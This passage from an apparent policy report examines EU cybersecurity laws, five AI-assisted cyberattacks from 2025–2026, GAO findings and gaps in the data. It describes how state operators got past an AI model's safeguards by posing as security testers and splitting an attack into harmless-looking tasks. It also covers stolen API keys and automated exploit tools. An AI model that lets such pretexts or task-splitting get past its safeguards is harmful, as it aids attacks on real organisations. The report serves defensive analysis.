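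Britain has no comparable law, yet its AI Security Institute published test results for Mythos Preview in April. The institute already had experienced staff, and that seems to have mattered more than the Commission's legal power to require access, which was due to start in August. That power is now in force, so the next Mythos-class model will allow a fairer comparison between Britain and the EU.

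Access to Mythos also isn't the same as a safety test. ENISA could use the model to find flaws in European software, as other Glasswing members do, without measuring how much it would help an attacker.

An American order could also block the Commission's access to a model. Lutnick's June ban on foreign users would have covered the AI Office's European staff. If the Commission demanded access during a similar ban, the developer would have to disobey either the Commission or the American government.

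### Reporting flaws that attackers are using

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements" sold in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirmed that day. This duty also covers products that were already on sale.

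A manufacturer has to report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. Flaws found through good-faith testing are exempt, so manufacturers don't have to report the tens of thousands that Glasswing members found unless an attacker exploits them. China's rule applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw.

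The text of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) and ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) describe three reports:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The attack, and the EU countries where the product is sold, if known |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
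| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | The flaw's severity and impact, any known attacker, and details of the fix |

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers a product's updates. The first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer submits each report through a single website that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the *computer security incident response team* (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That team forwards it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow to do so, the response team can tell them instead.

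A manufacturer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Non-profit foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects, which the law calls *stewards*, can't be fined at all, and their reporting duty starts only in December 2027.

*Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic analysis of the law, compares the trigger for the European reporting duty with that for the American list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. Both depend on evidence of real attacks, but the European duty applies even before a flaw has a CVE number or a remedy. The European reports are also confidential and go mainly to authorities, whereas the American list is public.

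This narrow trigger should keep the number of reports manageable. If attackers still use fewer than 4% of known flaws, as CISA estimated in 2021, manufacturers would have to report fewer than 2,000 of the 48,000 flaws added to the CVE list in 2025, or about five a day. Several manufacturers might report the same flaw in a shared library, but European officials would have far less to read than the analysts behind Gold Eagle, which invites AI findings in bulk.

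The reporting duty doesn't require manufacturers to write patches quickly. The final report is due 14 days after a fix exists, so a manufacturer that takes a year to produce the fix can still file its report on time. While systems remain exposed, the early warning mainly helps defenders put temporary protections in place.

The requirements that start in December 2027 could do more to speed up repair. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Many consumer products will have to install these updates automatically unless the owner opts out. That should help people who never get round to patching, but it won't cover professional networks or factories, where an automatic update could interrupt work. The requirements also won't cover products on the market before that date unless the manufacturer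 substantially modifies them.

### Do early reports put users at risk?

In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that reporting unpatched flaws to governments could put users in danger. They wanted manufacturers to report only after a remedy was available. As with Gold Eagle, reports of unpatched flaws could leak, or a government's own hackers could use them. Virkkunen later put the grey-market price of a major flaw at over €1 million in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

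The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but added several protections. The early warning doesn't have to explain how the exploit works, and the 72-hour notification has to describe only its general nature. Authorities may share information about an unpatched flaw only under strict security rules and with people who need it. In exceptional circumstances, the team that receives a report can delay passing it on, for instance while the finder and the manufacturer work on a coordinated disclosure. In rarer cases, such as when passing on the details would create a high and imminent risk, even ENISA gets only an outline at first.

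At least one attacker already knows about the flaw by the time the EU's duty applies, so secrecy mostly protects users from other attackers. This makes the EU's rule easier to defend than China's. Secrecy still matters, though, because a flaw is much less dangerous when one spy agency uses it against a few targets than when many ransomware gangs use it widely.

Delaying a report also has drawbacks. Suppose a manufacturer learns of an attack on day 0, sends the early warning on day 1 and publishes a patch on day 20. If the first response team holds the report until the patch is ready, teams in other countries lose 19 days in which they could have told hospitals or power companies to disconnect the product. If it forwards the report at once, up to 26 other national teams learn of an unpatched flaw. The better choice depends on how quickly the attacks are spreading and how well those teams keep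 secrets.

The protections are weakest against misuse by governments. The specialists had asked for an explicit ban on using reports for spying or hacking, but the articles on reporting don't contain one. A manufacturer can ask for a delay, but it can't keep the report from the national team that gets reports first. A company that distrusts that country's intelligence service has little choice but to report, unless it moves its main establishment.

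The EU law does deal with one of Gold Eagle's problems. Under the law, merely submitting a report doesn't increase a company's liability, and this protection, unlike the American one, has no expiry date.

### The first months of reporting

ENISA opened the website on 11 September, the day the duty began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes the first version as basic. Companies have to fill in a form by hand because their systems can't send reports automatically, and the site is only in English. A manufacturer that picks the wrong country's team may have to submit the report again, which is inconvenient with a 24-hour deadline. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports of other flaws in a later phase.

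These are ordinary problems for a new government website, and typing in reports by hand is tolerable for a handful a year. Manual entry would become a bigger problem if AI helped attackers exploit many more flaws, since large software makers might then face several deadlines at once.

### Reach, staff and proof

Both laws apply to companies anywhere that sell in the EU, but the Commission has most power over those with European customers to lose. If a Chinese developer earned nothing in Europe and published an open-weight model without following the rules, the Commission would struggle to collect a fine and couldn't recall the files. The rules are easier to enforce against a Chinese router maker, because it needs European importers and shops, and authorities can take its products off the shelves.

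The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover volunteers who give their software away. A company that builds a volunteer's library into its router must report attacks that exploit the library in that router, but the report may not help much if the volunteer has no time to write the fix.

Enforcement of the AI Act also depends on politics. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google about $1 billion in July under a different law. The leading developers are American, so the Commission may hesitate to impose a large fine or block a model, even when its legal case is good.

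Virkkunen told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But they have to cover every systemic risk, including biological weapons and manipulation, and their British counterparts needed five months to build a single hacking test. The Scientific Panel adds 60 independent experts, most of whom have other jobs. The office can probably question several developers at once, but it would struggle to test every new model thoroughly. The Cyber Resilience Act has more people to do the work because it involves national teams and authorities, though a manufacturer's main establishment may be in a country with a small team.

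No one has yet shown that either law reduces attacks. If companies contain their tests better in 2027, the AI Act may be part of the cause, but the summer's incidents had already given them a strong reason to do so. Britain's institute tightened its own testing although no EU law required it to.

The effect of the Cyber Resilience Act should be easier to measure, because the reports will show when manufacturers learned of attacks and when they released fixes. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the reporting website are both due by September 2028. If companies just too large for the small-company exemption report within 24 hours much more often than those just small enough to qualify, that would be good evidence that the threat of a fine speeds up reporting.

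## Which real attacks would each approach have prevented?

Nobody has measured how many attacks any of these policies has prevented. A rough alternative is to ask what would have stopped real attacks in which criminals or states used AI. In the five cases below, the attackers seem to have used models that were already on sale or free to download, so a review of the strongest new models would probably not have stopped any of these attacks. Better protection for passwords and access keys would have stopped one and made two others harder.

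### Five attacks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the work, such as looking for weaknesses, writing exploits and trying out stolen logins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported logins that didn't work.

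Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker took over more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the edge of company networks, in more than 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes the attacker as one person or a small group with limited skill, who used at least two commercial AI services that the report doesn't name. The attacker logged in through management pages that were open to the internet and had weak passwords, and didn't exploit any flaw in the devices. Amazon could study the operation in detail because the attacker had left plans, victims' details and code on a publicly accessible server.

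In May Google reported what it believes is the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web, and it let an attacker skip *two-factor authentication*, the second check after a password. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and thinks Claude Mythos is unlikely too, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*.

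Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse since December 2025, describes the largest thefts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, used Claude in several operations. One member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys developers had left in them. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also breached one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic detected and banned the accounts.

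The fifth case is the patch-analysing tool that Google found in November. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tool also launches the exploits it writes, without human help at any stage. It uses frontier models and models running on the hackers' own machines. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, but Otto gives no number of victims.

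| Attack | Did a government body test the model before release? | Did safeguards or account monitoring matter? | Was there a patch? | Would basic measures have been enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Possibly | Safeguards failed, and monitoring ended it after some break-ins | Not known | Probably not |
| FortiGate logins, early 2026 | Not known | No sign that they did | Not needed for the first break-in | Yes |
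| AI-developed zero-day, May 2026 | Not known | No sign that they did | Only after Google reported the flaw | Perhaps, with strong passwords |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Possibly | Monitoring led to bans after large thefts | Irrelevant to most break-ins | Often, but not two-factor authentication alone |
| Automated patch exploits, 2026 | Not known | Not known, and impossible for local models | Yes | Only with very fast patching |

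### Would a test have kept the models from attackers?

The answers about testing are uncertain because no investigator published the exact model version used. Anthropic has had a testing agreement with the American government since August 2024, so officials may well have examined the versions of Claude used in the two Anthropic cases.

But a test might not have led anyone to hold those models back. The Claude models available in September 2025 were older than Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated attack. A result like that would have given officials little reason to block the release. The Chinese group still got into real organisations because its operators steered the model and connected it to standard hacking tools. A study of how much the model helped skilled people would have been a better warning than a test of what it could do alone.

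The FortiGate attacker mostly needed help with planning and ordinary programming. Preventing that help would have required blocking most commercial models, a serious loss for everyone else. The zero-day is a problem for supporters of staged access, because the criminals seem to have managed without Mythos Preview, which was open only to selected organisations that spring.

In the cases it investigated up to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its best models, Fable and Mythos. All the attackers it caught were using Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Restricted access and stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away from the best models, but the attackers may also have found the weaker ones good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

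The same finding is relevant to the June shutdown of Fable 5. The government reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Anthropic's September report covers those weeks and includes no such case. This makes it somewhat less likely that the suspicion was correct, although officials may have had intelligence that Anthropic didn't.

### Catching attackers through their accounts

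The Chinese operators got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for security companies testing their clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days the company banned accounts, warned victims and contacted the authorities. This probably limited the damage, but it came too late for the organisations the group had already hacked.

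Anthropic's newer Cyber Verification Program requires proof of identity, which would have been a reasonable obstacle in this case because the operators had only claimed to be security professionals. A state could set up a front company with real staff and documents, but that takes time and leaves evidence.

The FortiGate attacker once gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working logins, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. A provider that screened for such requests would have had a good chance of noticing this one. AWS doesn't report whether either provider did.

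Monitoring works less well when the attacker uses someone else's account. ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI access keys from their victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case in Anthropic's report, a lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In such cases the AI company sees a paying customer's account, and the attacker doesn't have to pay for the model.

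No company can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The hackers behind the automated tool already had such models. Banning their accounts with AI companies would have cut them off from their best models, but they could have carried on with the ones on their own computers.

### Patches, passwords and access keys

The FortiGate campaign is the clearest case for basic security. Taking the management pages off the internet would have stopped the break-ins AWS observed, and two-factor authentication would have stopped nearly all of them. Once inside a network, the attacker tried to exploit several known flaws and mostly failed, often because the victim had patched them. AWS found that the attacker then moved on to easier targets, so some of these defences may have diverted attacks to other organisations.

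Two-factor authentication would not have been enough against the AI-developed zero-day, because the exploit was designed to bypass it. But the criminals still needed a valid username and password, so strong, unique passwords could have kept many of them out.

Coordinated disclosure may have prevented this attack. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, the maker issued a patch, and Google thinks its discovery may have stopped the criminals from using the exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered them. The patch will have protected some users, but nobody knows how many the criminals would otherwise have reached.

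The ShinyHunters affiliates often used access keys, which let one program connect to another. These keys usually work without a second check, so anyone who finds one inside an app can use it. Companies could have prevented many of the break-ins by keeping keys out of published code, replacing them regularly and limiting what each one opens. But one affiliate got in through a flaw in a software company's website, and others tricked employees by phone.

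Some attackers can also get round two-factor authentication by tricking the user. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that abused the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services. In attacks of this type, the victim approves the attacker's login and may also complete the second check. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

It is unclear whether patches would have helped against the Chinese espionage campaign, because Anthropic doesn't identify the flaws that Claude exploited. If the flaws were in the victims' own websites, no outside company could have supplied a patch, and the victims would have had to find the flaws themselves. An AI scan of their code might have found them.

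The automated tool depends on patches, so each of its victims could in principle have installed the patch before being attacked. But they might have had only a few days to do it. After the makers of PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them broken and probably AI-written. CISA's emergency order gave federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch.

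Attackers can also move fast once inside a network. In an intrusion at an internet provider, attackers using a tool called CyberStrikeAI planted hidden remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A security team could hardly have investigated an alert in that time. Dividing the network into sections beforehand, or automatically disconnecting a suspicious server, would have had a better chance of limiting the spread.

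### The GAO's findings and options

A November review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that AI mostly magnifies traditional attacks by making them faster, larger and more precise (*AI and Cybersecurity*, 2026). It also found that AI agents increasingly carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

One of the GAO's two examples is the FortiGate campaign, although its summary mentions only "several devices" and AWS counted more than 600. In the other, from June, an attacker had AI agents test malicious code against security products to find ways to avoid detection. That example has no known victim, so it can't show which defence would have worked.

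Defenders also use AI, for instance to analyse network traffic and find flaws in source code. Experts told the GAO that defenders are held back by poor data, high costs, a shortage of people with AI skills, inconsistent regulation and too little information sharing. The GAO also found no widely accepted way to evaluate how good generative AI is at attack or defence. It offers a menu of 16 options.

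| Goal | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Improve guidance and practice | Make security requirements consistent; share more threat information; reduce AI-related privacy risks; apply basic security measures better |
| Fill gaps in research | Study how to adopt AI safely; improve ways of identifying AI agents; provide more environments for testing AI |
| Govern the AI tools that defenders use | Keep a predictable fallback; require human approval for consequential actions; buy AI according to its risks; check its output; check that it is worth having; appoint a senior privacy official; restrict unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it |
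| Strengthen the workforce | Maintain existing security skills; build AI expertise |

Better use of basic measures would have helped most in the five attacks. Sharing information could also have helped, especially against stolen keys, since the key's owner, the AI company and the next victim each see only part of the attack. Human approval for consequential actions is harder to judge, because it could stop a defender's AI tool from wrongly shutting down a hospital system but would be too slow against an attack that spreads in 13 minutes.

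The GAO's options concern how organisations use AI for security. None would restrict the release of a model, but the GAO didn't consider such restrictions and reject them. The report is therefore little help in choosing between release controls and patching.

### What the five attacks can't show

These five attacks are a poor sample. Anthropic says it chose its September cases because they were notable and novel, so they probably make attackers look more ambitious than they usually are. A larger collection, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026, including scams with faked voices and video. In 170 of them, nobody has named the model, so nobody can check whether it had been tested. For 201 of the 289, the collection found only one independent publisher.

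AI developers can report only the misuse they detect. Anthropic based another study on 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse in the year to March 2026, so the study leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with downloaded ones, and investigators trace half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. The public record would then show 50 attacks with hosted models and 10 with downloaded ones. Hosted models would appear to be behind 83% of the attacks instead of half, and restricting them would look much more useful than it is.

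Investigators may also fail to notice that an attacker used AI. Google recognised the AI-developed zero-day partly by its explanatory comments, which a more careful criminal would have deleted. Similar clues could also make AI's part in an attack look bigger than it was, because people can copy AI-written code into their own.

Prevented attacks are the hardest to count. If a criminal never gets a model because its developer held it back, there is no break-in to investigate. An attack that fails because a company installed a patch in time may leave only an unread log entry. The FortiGate case is a rare exception because the attacker kept notes on what had failed and left them on a public server, but the notes cover only one attacker, who was not very skilled.

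### Has exploitation changed since April?

Attackers do seem to be exploiting more zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, up from a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight in 2025. If exploited zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, the chance of seeing 22 or more in a given month would be about 0.2%, and the chance of at least one such month in eight would be about 2%. Chance is more plausible than these figures suggest, because one group may use several zero-days and so they often come in clusters, but a real increase still seems likely.

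The cause is much harder to establish. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July, Fable 5 returned that month, and Kimi K3 gave attackers a strong model they could run themselves. Defenders were also using AI to look for attacks, so they may have detected zero-days they would previously have missed. Nobody has published enough about the August attacks to distinguish between these explanations, or to show that a stricter release policy would have prevented any of the attacks.

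The Fable 5 shutdown can't be evaluated from these numbers either. At 11 a month, Google would expect to count six or seven exploited zero-days in 18 days. Even a drop to three would be weak evidence that the shutdown worked, because a count that low would happen by chance about one time in ten. Also, the attackers Anthropic caught were using models that the shutdown didn't affect.

Attackers' methods were changing before any of the 2026 measures. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that flaws in outside companies' software accounted for 2.9% of the break-ins it observed among its customers in the first half of 2025 and 44.5% in the second. The share attributed to weak or missing passwords and other credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. These figures cover only some customers, but if the shares can change this much in six months, a similar change after a new policy would be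 weak evidence that the policy caused it.

Another problem with counts of AI-enabled attacks is that people have only recently begun looking for them. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. AI itself carried out at least part of the attack in 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents only in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. The increase is probably real, but better detection and greater public interest must account for some of it.

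### Data for a better test

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found that no widely accepted framework exists for tracking AI's hacking abilities. Some useful data would be fairly easy to publish. For each attack, AI companies could report exactly which model version was used, whether a government body had tested it, and how the attacker got access. Victims could tell a trusted body whether a patch existed, when it came out, and whether they had installed it. AI companies could also report how many hacking requests they refused and, as far as they can tell, how many of the people who made them later succeeded with another model.

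Investigators could also learn more from failed attacks. In October Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) described a hacker whose AI agents had allegedly breached more than 100 companies' websites for about $5,000. The agents attacked over 1,200 websites, according to Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), so about 1,100 apparently were not breached. Researchers could compare the patches, passwords and settings of the breached and unbreached sites to estimate which measures worked against the same attacker in the same period.

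Staged access would need a different comparison, between products whose makers get a model early and similar products whose makers don't. Suppose attackers exploit 10 flaws a month in each group before early access begins. If that later rises to 12 in the first group and 20 in the second, early access may have kept attackers from exploiting about eight more a month. But Anthropic chose its early partners because their software was important, so similar products would be hard to find. Attackers might also switch from the protected products to the others, which would make early access look more effective than it was. Researchers would have to check whether the total number of attacks had fallen too.
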